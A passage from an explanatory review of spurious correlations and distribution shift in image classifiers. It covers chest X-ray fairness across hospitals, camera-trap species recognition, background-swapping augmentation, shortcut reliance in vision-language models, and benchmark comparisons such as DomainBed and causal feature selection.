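Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. The correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age. It was −0.50 for detecting collapsed lungs with patients grouped by sex and race together, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the sixteen combinations of condition and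 patient grouping, and only weakly positive in three more.

Yang and colleagues then asked how to choose a model for a new hospital without data from it. Among models with a good AUC in Boston, those that encoded the least about the subgroup had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than those with the smallest gap in Boston. This held over 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Of the six training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap at the new sites. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, exaggerate the strength of this evidence because they come from comparing 1,000 resamplings of the same results. More resamplings would make the p-values even smaller.

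This is the best evidence in favour of removal, and it does not contradict the futility proof, which applies only when training and test data have the same distribution. Jones and colleagues also compared accuracy within each subgroup, whereas Yang and colleagues measured the gap between subgroups, which can shrink because the better-served subgroup gets worse. Yang and colleagues tested at new sites only with chest X-rays, the type of image for which removal did the least damage in the 660 runs.

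A model can also become unfair at a new hospital because the shift affects one subgroup more than another. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a model trained on CheXpert images from Stanford called sick women and sick men healthy about equally often. On the Boston images, this error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men. Hiding the patient's sex might not have prevented this, since the difference could come from changes in how disease looks or how people label it.

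## Should a wildlife classifier ignore the background?

The landscape in a photograph is useful evidence about the animal in it, just as age is useful evidence for Alzheimer's disease. But a classifier can also learn details of the landscape that are informative at only one spot. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) begins with pictures of cows given to a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For one picture of cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another beach picture, the closest label was "mammal".

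To measure the problem properly, Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which ecologists leave in one place to take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. Each camera's background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses the framing. Their dataset has 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal such as bobcats and coyotes. They trained on images that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days, then tested on images from the same ten cameras on odd-numbered days and on images from nine other cameras.

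| Classification error | Training cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error more than doubled at new cameras, although the species were the same and their overall proportions were similar. Cropping halved the error at new cameras, but the ratio between the errors at new and familiar cameras stayed just as bad. A crop still contains a little background and keeps the camera's lighting and angle.

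More pictures from the same cameras barely helped. Accuracy on crops from new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimate that a classifier needs 20 times as many examples of a species to do as well at a new camera as at a familiar one. This estimate is rough because the fitted lines behind it explain only about a quarter of the variation.

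The WILDS benchmark includes a larger version of this test, iWildCam. Its training set has 129,809 images from 243 cameras in several countries, and its test set comes from 48 other cameras. One of the 182 classes is "empty", for the roughly one in three images with no animal. Koh and colleagues score models by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and averages the results, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. After ordinary training, macro F1 was 47.0 on new images from the training cameras and 31.0 on images from the new cameras.

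### Habitat and scenery

A camera's location determines two kinds of background. One is the habitat, such as dry Kenyan savanna or Guatemalan forest, which affects which animals walk past. The other is incidental scenery, such as whether there are two trees in the frame or three. Gao and colleagues make this distinction but don't draw a selection diagram, so the one below is an interpretation.

```
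               ┌───► habitat ───► species
               │        │            │
  [S] ───► location     └──► image ◄─┘
               │               ▲
               └───► scenery ──┘
```

Leaving out the background made the prediction stable in the bird diagram at the start, but it makes the prediction unstable here. If the model uses only the animal's appearance, the path S → location → habitat → species is open, because different places have different animals. Adding the habitat to the inputs blocks that path, so a prediction from appearance and habitat passes the transfer test. Once the habitat is known, the scenery adds no information about the species. A prediction from the raw image still fails the test, because the image is a collider between scenery and species.

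The background matters little when the picture of the animal is sharp, but camera traps often catch animals at night, in motion or behind a bush. Suppose a brown blur must be either an impala, which lives in African savanna, or a white-lipped peccary, which lives in the forests of Central and South America, and both species are equally likely to produce such a blur. In iWildCam, impalas make up about 4% of the images and peccaries about 3%. A model that ignores the background would give "impala" a probability of 57% whether the background was dry grassland or rainforest. Anyone who looked at the vegetation would be nearly certain which animal it was in both cases.

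The diagram assumes that location affects the species only through habitat. Two forests on different continents can look alike but have different animals, so "habitat" has to include the region, which the background may only partly reveal. If local conditions such as a nearby waterhole also matter, the diagram needs an arrow directly from location to species, and then no prediction from the picture is perfectly stable.

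The backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set are unrelated to the birds by construction, so they can't help identify a bird the way its real habitat can. A method that removes all background information therefore loses no accuracy on this benchmark, and its score doesn't measure how much accuracy it would lose on photos from a real forest.

### Why more images per camera do not cure it

Gao and colleagues sort image features by whether they vary between domains and whether they help predict the label across all possible domains.

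| | Much the same at every camera | Varies between cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to predict the species | The animal | Habitat |
| Does not help | Which way the animal faces | Scenery |

Scenery is useless across all possible cameras, but it can look useful across the few in a training set. Gao and colleagues call this a finite-domain effect. Imagine four training cameras, two in savanna and two in forest, and 500 yes/no details of scenery, each settled by a coin toss when someone installs the camera. A given detail has a 1 in 8 chance of separating the savanna cameras from the forest ones exactly, so about 62 of the 500 will do so by luck. A million more photographs from these cameras would leave all 62 in place, because nobody tosses the coins again. With 20 cameras, ten in each habitat, the expected number of such details is about 0.001. (A network can also combine several details, and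 it takes more cameras to rule that out.)

The paper's theory makes this precise for linear regression. The label depends on the animal and on the camera's habitat, and the model sees noisy measurements of the habitat and the scenery. Together these have p dimensions, and the model trains on D cameras with unlimited images from each. Let K be the error that comes from losing all information about habitat. Compared with the best possible model, the expected extra error at new cameras is then:

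- at least K × (1 − D/p) with ordinary training, if D is less than p
- exactly K if training randomises the whole background
- at most K times a quantity that shrinks like (log D)/D if training randomises only the scenery and D is large enough

None of these bounds depends on the number of images per camera, because the theory assumes it is infinite. In the paper's simulations, habitat has 5 dimensions and scenery has 500. With those values and 250 cameras, the bounds give an extra error of at least 0.50K for ordinary training, K for a model that ignores the background, and no more than about 0.034K for one that ignores only the scenery.

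These bounds also fit an odd result from Beery and colleagues, who found that accuracy at new cameras hardly changed when they increased the number of training cameras from two to ten. With p = 505, that increase lowers the first bound only from 99.6% to 98.0% of K. Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten cameras.

### Three kinds of augmentation

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images while keeping their labels. Different alterations break different links in the diagram.

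Generic augmentation, such as flipping or cropping the picture, changes features unrelated to location. It leaves the habitat and scenery unchanged, so the accidental link between scenery and species remains. In the theory, which assumes unlimited images, this augmentation makes no difference. In simulations with only 5,000 images, it helped because it made individual images harder to memorise.

Domain-invariant augmentation is meant to randomise everything that varies between cameras. This randomisation breaks the link from location to scenery, but it also makes the habitat in the picture unrelated to the animal.

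Targeted augmentation, which Gao and colleagues propose, randomises the scenery and leaves the habitat alone. They designed one version for each of three datasets:

- **iWildCam:** cut out the animal and paste it onto a background from a training camera that also recorded that species.
- **Camelyon17**, the lymph-node slides from five hospitals: randomly vary the colours of the two dyes, without touching the shapes of the cells.
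- **BirdCalls**, a set of recordings with nine training microphones: paste a bird's call into another recording from the same region, then vary the volume settings. The background insects, which differ between the Amazon and Hawaii, still fit the bird.

The table gives the results on new cameras, hospitals and microphones. Camelyon17 is scored by accuracy and the other two by macro F1.

| | Ordinary training | Best competing method | Pasted anywhere | Targeted |
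|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Camelyon17 | – | 75.3 | – | 90.5 |
| BirdCalls | 27.8 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

The gain on the tissue slides is by far the largest, probably because stain colour is easy to alter without disturbing anything else. It is harder to separate a forest from its individual trees. Targeted augmentation helped less when the starting point was CLIP, the network trained on images and captions, raising the score from 43.5 to 45.5 on iWildCam and from 96.0% to 97.1% on Camelyon17.

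The "pasted anywhere" column is the most direct test of whether to ignore the background. It uses the same cut-outs but drops the restriction on where they are pasted, so an impala can be pasted into a Guatemalan forest. This lowered scores by 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls, which supports the claim that habitat is worth keeping.

But pasting animals onto any background still beat ordinary training by 4.5 points on iWildCam, so most of the 6.3-point gain came from varying the scenery and a smaller part from preserving the habitat. Under the linear theory, we would expect a method that discards habitat to do worse than this. The reason may be that the theory assumes unlimited images. In the simulations with 5,000 images, domain-invariant augmentation also beat ordinary training when there were few domains. If someone can't tell habitat from scenery, randomizing the whole background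 may therefore still be better than leaving it alone. The method matters, though, because most of the methods that push a network's features to be the same at every camera scored below ordinary training on iWildCam.

Pasting animals only where their species occurs is also a fairly crude way to preserve habitat. A species recorded by only one training camera can be pasted only onto that camera's backgrounds, so its scenery is not randomised much. Each camera's scenery also remains correlated with the species recorded there. The BirdCalls rule uses whole regions, which partly avoids this second problem, and the restriction helped more there.

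All of this requires knowledge of the dataset, and for iWildCam an outline of every animal. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to need neither. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, whose strengths hold much of its colour and lighting and whose positions hold most of its shapes. The method mixes the wave strengths of two images from different domains, keeps the positions from the first, and then blends in some of the second image's pixels. It beat other general-purpose methods by 3.0 points on iWildCam, 4.9 on Camelyon17 and 6.4 on BirdCalls, and also beat the augmentations designed for each dataset. However, it needs unlabelled images from the new domain. The mixing also doesn't separate habitat from scenery, so the method's success is hard to attribute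 to that distinction, even though the distinction motivated it.

### What camera-trap projects do now

New locations are still a problem for wildlife classifiers. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) presents a model for 31 classes, mostly British mammals. It warns that camera trap models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals" and that accuracy routinely drops at a new site.

The usual remedy is to crop the image to the animal before classifying it. According to *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), the standard first step is now MegaDetector, a network that finds animals of any species and discards empty frames. A second network then names the animal. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) notes that classifying the crops is more accurate than classifying whole images. Finding an animal also transfers well between places. Beery and colleagues' earlier detectors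 scored about 85% at both old and new cameras when they used the most confident detection in each burst of pictures.

Cropping removes most of the information about habitat. But the second network, which classifies the crop, is usually specific to a region, and a classifier trained only on British animals cannot label an animal "impala". Choosing a regional classifier in effect restores some of the habitat information that the crop removed.

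*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that ecologists mostly need a model that keeps working at one site, where seasons and migration change both the animals and the background. With a single camera, location is constant, so the path through it is closed, much as in a single hospital. The selection node would instead point into the season, which affects both the vegetation and the animals. Beery and colleagues had already found in 2018 that splitting the data at a single date made the test harder even at the same cameras, so they alternated days between training and testing.

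### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Cutting out every animal by hand is slow. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, reduce the work to a few hundred images. Their method, AutoBackSwap, has three steps:

1. Divide each of a few hundred images into a 16 × 16 grid, mark the squares that contain the object, and train a small network to do the same for the rest of the dataset.
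2. Cut out the objects and have an image generator fill the holes, which gives a set of complete backgrounds.
3. Train the classifier on random combinations of objects and backgrounds, with the objects resized, rotated and moved.

For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 images in a little over four hours. The classifier trained with AutoBackSwap had a worst-group accuracy more than two points above that of the next best method, last-layer retraining (90.7%). The gain was larger when Roder and Schweighofer removed all the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the training set. AutoBackSwap still reached 92.2%, while the next best method, which used an exact outline of every bird, reached 79.1%. Last-layer retraining fell to 15.1% and ordinary training to 33.4%.

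Because those groups are empty, AutoBackSwap has to assume that a waterbird on land looks like a waterbird pasted onto land. This is true by construction on Waterbirds, whose test images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

AutoBackSwap had mixed results on Spawrious, a benchmark of four dog breeds in generated scenes. On the hardest version, it raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3%, though the method that uses exact outlines did slightly better. On one of the easy versions, AutoBackSwap made no difference.

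The quality of the cut-outs matters more than the quality of the filling. Replacing the image generator with the image's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points. Marking too many squares in the training labels also did little harm, but accuracy dropped sharply when the labels marked only squares entirely inside the bird, presumably because parts of the bird then stayed in the background.

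AutoBackSwap treats the whole background, including habitat, as irrelevant, which suits Waterbirds and Spawrious. On camera-trap images it would resemble the "pasted anywhere" experiment, so it would probably help but discard some useful evidence.

### When the edits themselves mislead

Editing can also create a new cue. Suppose someone tries to balance Waterbirds by pasting extra waterbirds onto land and leaves the other pictures untouched. A visible seam around the bird would then indicate a waterbird, and a network could learn to look for seams. The blurred X-rays in the subgroup experiments worked the same way. Pasting both kinds of bird onto both backgrounds makes seams equally common in each class, so they no longer help distinguish the classes.

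A badly cut outline is harder to neutralise, because a thin rim of water left around each waterbird would preserve the old shortcut in every new picture. Roder and Schweighofer therefore use two cut-offs: a strict one for the object, to exclude most of the background, and a separate one for the background, to remove all of the object. They also warn that implausible composites could cause failures that their benchmarks would not detect.

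Editing the background can also accidentally change the animal. An image generator that replaces a lake with a meadow might turn the duck into a pheasant, while the label still reads "waterbird". In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi works out how many such mistakes training can tolerate. The number depends on which other shortcuts remain.

In the watermarked version of Waterbirds, the watermark favours its class by 9 to 1. If the edits randomise only the background, and a fraction δ of the edited images shows the wrong kind of bird, the bird favours its class by (1 − δ) to δ. The bird outweighs the watermark as long as δ is below 10%. But waterbirds are only 21% of the images, so a waterbird also has to overcome odds of 3.8 to 1 against its class, which lowers the limit to about 3%. If the edits randomise the watermark too, the limit is 21%.

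The experiments roughly agree with the corrected limits. With only the background randomised, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when Alavi deliberately made 5% of the edits faulty. With both cues randomised, the network tolerated more faulty edits, but when 20% or more were faulty it always predicted the more common class. Alavi added the correction for unequal classes only after the original limits, 10% and 50%, proved too optimistic, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

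In practice, at most 0.3% of the automatic edits damaged the object, but many had the milder fault of leaving the background largely unchanged. The edits still raised worst-group accuracy from 55.1% to 73.2% on one hard version of Spawrious and from 34.1% to 46.5% on another. They didn't help on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits.

Automatic checks do not reliably catch edits that change the object. Alavi also trained a network to generate edits, using CLIP to check whether the object was still present. The network learned to paint over the object, and between 79% and 92% of those edits passed this check. Alavi's method uses a small audit, which worked better. It checks 50 edits of each kind against the true labels and drops any kind that changes the object too often. On the watermarked birds, worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it.

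## Do large pretrained models take the same shortcuts?

Many people now classify images with vision-language models that have had no labelled examples of the task, which researchers call zero-shot classification. These models learn from huge collections of images with accompanying text, mostly from the web. CLIP, for example, turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how similar they are. To sort birds with CLIP, someone compares each photograph with "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" and takes the closer match. Newer models combine an image network with a language model and answer questions in words.

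### An undocumented source domain

With Waterbirds, we know how the backgrounds came to be linked to the labels in the source domain. For a zero-shot model, the source domain is the pretraining set. It can contain billions of pairs, and nobody has recorded what is in the background of each. The benchmark papers for these models contain no selection diagrams, so this one is an interpretation:

```
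  [S?] ───► setting ◄─── object ◄─── [S?]
               │            │
               └─► image ◄──┘
                     │
                     ▼
                  caption ◄─── [S?]
```

Photographs on the web may differ from a user's photographs in which objects they show, where those objects are and how people describe them. Without knowing the pretraining set, we can't rule out any of these differences, so S has to point into every variable, and we can't draw any conclusions from such a diagram. Representation transplants and other methods that compare source domains don't help either, because the pretraining set isn't divided into domains.

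Filtering adds a sampling node to the selection diagram. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports that the image-caption pairs in the DataComp pretraining sets were selected by CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption. Selection therefore depends on both the image and the caption, which makes the sampling node a collider and can create associations that don't exist on the web. For example, such a filter might drop a photograph of a duck in a car park because CLIP failed to recognise the duck there.

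A larger dataset solves only part of the problem. The Waterbirds training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land, about 5% of its waterbird images. In a collection with a million photographs of waterbirds, the same share would be 50,000, enough to learn what such birds look like. But ducks live near water, so the background would still be informative, and a model that fits the collection well would still use it when the bird is hard to see.

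### Finding cues in ordinary photographs

Even without a usable diagram, researchers can check whether a model's answers about an object depend on its surroundings. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated this check:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear near an object, such as a feeder near a bird. Further prompts remove any that are part of the object or hard to detect.
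2. An object detector scores every photograph in a collection for each remaining cue.
3. The model under test answers three versions of "Is there a bird in the image?" for the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest.
4. The gap is the difference in how often the model answers yes. The method keeps the cue with the largest gap.

The procedure runs once on photographs that contain the object and once on photographs that don't. The table shows how often five models answered yes on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

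| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, no cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

These gaps are for the worst cue found for each object and model, so they overstate the effect of a typical cue. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using them to rank models. Qwen3.5, from February 2026, is the newest of the five models. Its recognition gap was smaller than Qwen2-VL's on COCO but larger on ImageNet, at 13.8 points against 6.7.

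The comparison is also observational. A fire hydrant in a warehouse lacks the usual street, but it may also be dismantled or half hidden, which would make it harder to recognise against any background. To get closer to an experiment, Hosseini and colleagues deleted the object from each image. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO images with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. The shape of the hole may have revealed some objects, but that wouldn't obviously explain the difference between the two rates.

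Prompting didn't close the gaps, even when the prompt named the strongest cue and warned against relying on it. A simple classifier trained only on features from an image network had an average gap of about six points, so at least part of the problem arises before the language model is involved.

### SpuriVerse

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from real mistakes instead of a list of cues. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. When prompted, it attributed 1,717 of these errors to misleading cues, and human reviewers accepted 194. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The team kept a question if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. That left 124 questions,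 each with its own cue. For instance, an umbrella on a sunny day can lead a model to answer that it is raining.

In the June 2025 preprint of *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, the best of 15 models got 37.9% of the 124 original questions right, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. In the final version, the best score is 35.0%. Llama-3.2-11B, one of the two top models in the preprint, fell from 37.9% to 25.3%, which shows how unstable scores on so few questions are.

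Scores below chance are less bad than they sound, because the questions were selected from those GPT-4o got wrong, and other models probably make similar errors. On the generated pictures with the cue, o4-mini scored highest at 50.5%, compared with its 83.7% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

Yang, Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on some of the cues and tested them on others. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

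| Fine-tuned on | Original questions with unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original questions | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

They conclude that models can learn a general skill of avoiding shortcuts, though with some loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The evidence is weaker than the 43-point gain suggests, because each test used only about 25 original questions. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, also noticed that option B is correct in more than 60% of SpuriVerse's questions. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the models a new shortcut, preferring B, which would also lower their accuracy on ordinary questions. This preference is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but it could explain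 much of it.

Ye and colleagues shuffled the answer options before running their own tests. Their scores, from December 2025, appear to be the newest for SpuriVerse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.5% on a set of 1,200 questions, and most of the pictures in that set must have been generated. Accuracy rose to 53.8% when a separate language model, trained on 641 other questions, did the reasoning. This model doesn't receive the image and can only get information about it by sending the vision model short factual questions. The vision model never receives the original question, so a cue in the image can affect the result only if it comes up in one of the vision model's answers. We don't know how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

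### Background-invariant representations

Fine-tuning on many cues leaves open what a model has learned to ignore. The method that Zaazou and Thomas published in May 2026 targets only the background. It starts from a regularity in the embeddings of vision-language models: the embedding of a bird on a beach is close to the sum of the embeddings of the bird alone and the beach alone. They measured this on 300,000 composite images with

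score = cosine similarity of v(bird on beach) and v(bird) + v(beach)

where 1 means a perfect match in direction. The average was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for similar networks trained on ImageNet labels. The scores need a baseline, though, because embeddings of natural images tend to point in similar directions. If any two embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.7, the score would be 0.76 even for a composite unrelated to its parts.

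As described earlier, the network learns to produce the average embedding of one bird pasted onto K random backgrounds. If embeddings are roughly additive, that average is

average ≈ v(bird) + (1/K) × [v + … + v]

As K grows, the second term approaches the embedding of an average background. This term is the same for every bird, so it can't help distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The averaged embedding would stop depending on any particular background even without additivity, but additivity keeps it close to the embedding of the bird. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced the averages with two arbitrary targets, one for each class, worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on composites but fell as low as 11.7% on real photographs.

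After this preparation, they froze the network and fitted an ordinary last layer to Waterbirds.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original features, zero-shot | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Original features, last layer trained at 95% correlation | 61.6% | 67.4% |
| Original features, last layer trained at 100% correlation | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Invariant features, zero-shot | 72.1% | 59.1% |
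| Invariant features, last layer trained at 95% correlation | 92.1% | 93.2% |
| Invariant features, last layer trained at 100% correlation | 91.8% | 92.7% |

Last-layer retraining can do about as well at 95% correlation, but at 100% there are no exceptions for it to weight more heavily. A high score then has to come from outside knowledge, in this case the pasted images, which break the link between bird and background before the network is trained on the task. Background swapping succeeds at 100% for the same reason.

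The advantage of averaging over classifying the same pasted images depends on the starting network. With four CLIP networks pretrained on different data, the averaging method scored between 91.1% and 92.2% at 100% correlation, while the classifier scored between 63.6% and 87.4%. The invariance also extended to objects the network had not been prepared on. Zaazou and Thomas prepared a network on vehicles other than trucks and motorbikes, then trained its last layer on real photographs with every car on grass and every truck on water. Worst-group accuracy was 30 points higher than with the original features. But the network became worse at recognising scenes, so it would be a poor choice where habitat is useful evidence.

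### Better coverage or a different test?

Zero-shot scores on the older benchmarks have risen a lot. In tests by Roder and Schweighofer, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 31.5% for CLIP and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which they prompted to ignore the background. On CelebA, classifiers with ordinary training often classified fewer than half of the blond men correctly, whereas Hosseini and colleagues measured 96.6% for Qwen2-VL. One possible reason is that pretraining now covers more combinations of object and background. Another is that the benchmarks no longer measure the shortcut, because it came from a skewed training set that a zero-shot model is not trained on.

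Reintroducing the skewed training set helps separate these explanations. Broad pretraining didn't protect models that later learned from skewed data: CLIP dropped to 24.5% and SigLIP 2 to 21.9%. This suggests that pretraining hadn't removed the tendency to use the background. The four CLIP networks pretrained on different data all scored between 19% and 23% in this test, so the choice of pretraining set made almost no difference.

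Zero-shot scores on Waterbirds also include errors that have little to do with the background. With invariant features, SigLIP 2 still got only 59.1% without task training, while a trained last layer on the same features reached more than 92%. The word "waterbird" may be the problem, since the benchmark's makers defined it by a list of species. (The preparation may also have loosened the match between images and text.)

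Hosseini and colleagues add that pasted birds look unnatural, so a model may get them wrong for that reason. They tested three models anyway, with the list of species in the prompt:

| Accuracy | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

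All of these images are composites, so pasting alone can't explain why each model did worse when the background didn't match the bird. The models seem to use the background, although a bird in the wrong place may also look more artificial than one in its usual setting.

CelebA is less informative now. Qwen2-VL's worst group is women without blond hair, at 74.8%, rather than blond men. In many of the cases where it disagrees with the label, people can't tell whether the hair is blond either. Some visual benchmarks may not require the image. The Decoder reported on a test in which researchers asked 200 visual questions without supplying pictures. Models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

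Some evidence also supports coverage. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 vision-language models, pretrained on 24 datasets, on UrbanCars, which pastes city and country cars onto city and country backgrounds and adds a second cue, such as a traffic light or a cow. Worst-group accuracy rose with the size of the pretraining set (a rank correlation of 0.41) but not with the size of the model (0.05). On images where both cues pointed to the wrong answer, the correlations were 0.54 for data size and 0.16 for model size. Coverage would predict this, because making a model larger without changing its training pairs adds no new combinations of objects and surroundings.

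The evidence that careful filtering helps is weaker. Sarridis and colleagues attribute DFNDR-2B's 25-point advantage over another dataset of similar size to curation alone, but the averages come from different models, and DFNDR-2B also uses a technique called dataset reinforcement. DataComp-1B, which is filtered, and CommonPool-1B, which is unfiltered data from the same source, make a closer comparison. Models trained on each averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA the average was 81.1% with the filtered data and 52.7% with the unfiltered data.

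Pretraining does not cover enough to remove the gaps that SpurLens found in ordinary photographs. Dataset size is also only a rough measure of coverage. A direct test would be to count the photographs in each pretraining set that show, for example, a pickup truck on a city street, and check whether accuracy on that group rises with the count.

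## Do causal methods beat ordinary training on real benchmarks?

Most of the large gains from removing shortcuts come from benchmarks whose makers knew the shortcut and often added it themselves. When researchers compare many methods on datasets with natural shifts and tune them all equally, ordinary training usually does about as well as any other method.

The best-known comparison is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They ran ordinary training and eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, PACS, OfficeHome and the camera traps of Terra Incognita, holding out one domain at a time for testing. For each method and test domain they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows the average accuracy over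 the seven datasets for six of the nine methods. The columns differ in the images used to choose the settings.

| Method | New images from the training domains | A training domain left out of training | Images from the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO, with domains as groups | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
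| DANN (adversary) | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| CORAL (matches covariances) | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point in any column. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning explain this, so some of the earlier gains probably came from weak baselines.

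With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM and ordinary training had nearly equal averages across the seven datasets, but IRM scored much higher on Colored MNIST (70.2% against 58.5%) and about 1.8 points lower on average on the other six. Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven where, by design, the link between cue and label reverses. IRM's advantage there disappeared (51.8% against 52.0%) when the settings were chosen on the training domains, where colour is a better guide than shape, so someone without labelled data from the new domain would not have benefited.

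"Ordinary training" in DomainBed also uses some knowledge about what may change. On the five datasets of natural images, every method trained on images with random crops, altered colours and occasional conversion to grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. Anyone who randomises colour assumes that colour may change between domains and that the label does not depend on it, the sort of claim a selection diagram records. The comparison is therefore evidence against the specialised training objectives, but it doesn't show that knowing what will change is useless. Targeted augmentation, which did well on the tissue slides, uses more specific knowledge of the same kind.

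WILDS provides less evidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Change is Hard* that the WILDS team evaluated only four methods, on five datasets. Most invariance methods scored below ordinary training on the WILDS camera-trap images.

### Do causes predict better than everything else?

Image benchmarks leave open whether a method failed because it never found the causal features or because those features don't help. Tables of records avoid this problem, since people can sort the columns by hand. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did so for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used three classes of feature:

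- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature.
- **Arguably causal:** all the causal features, plus those that plausibly affect the label or where the influence may run both ways.
- **Anticausal:** the label almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.

One task was to predict whether a person has diabetes, with racial groups as the domains. Education, sex, marital status and former smoking counted as causal. Obesity was only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease were anticausal. The number of features in each class varied widely between tasks.

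| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the training domains and the new ones. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and models that used only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features mostly predicted the more common label.

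The causal features gave lower accuracy, and their accuracy generally didn't drop less in a new domain either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all the features. The causal features had a clear advantage only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the majority label and so had little accuracy to lose.

In all five tasks with anticausal features, adding even those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. On their own, the anticausal features were no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

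Nastl and Hardt also looked for exceptions. IRM and four other causally motivated methods, which they could run on eight tasks, never beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data rarely returned any. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task, and only a few subsets, all in one task, did significantly better than the full set. In that task, which was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly, the better subsets all left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so this exception doesn't support restricting models to causal features.

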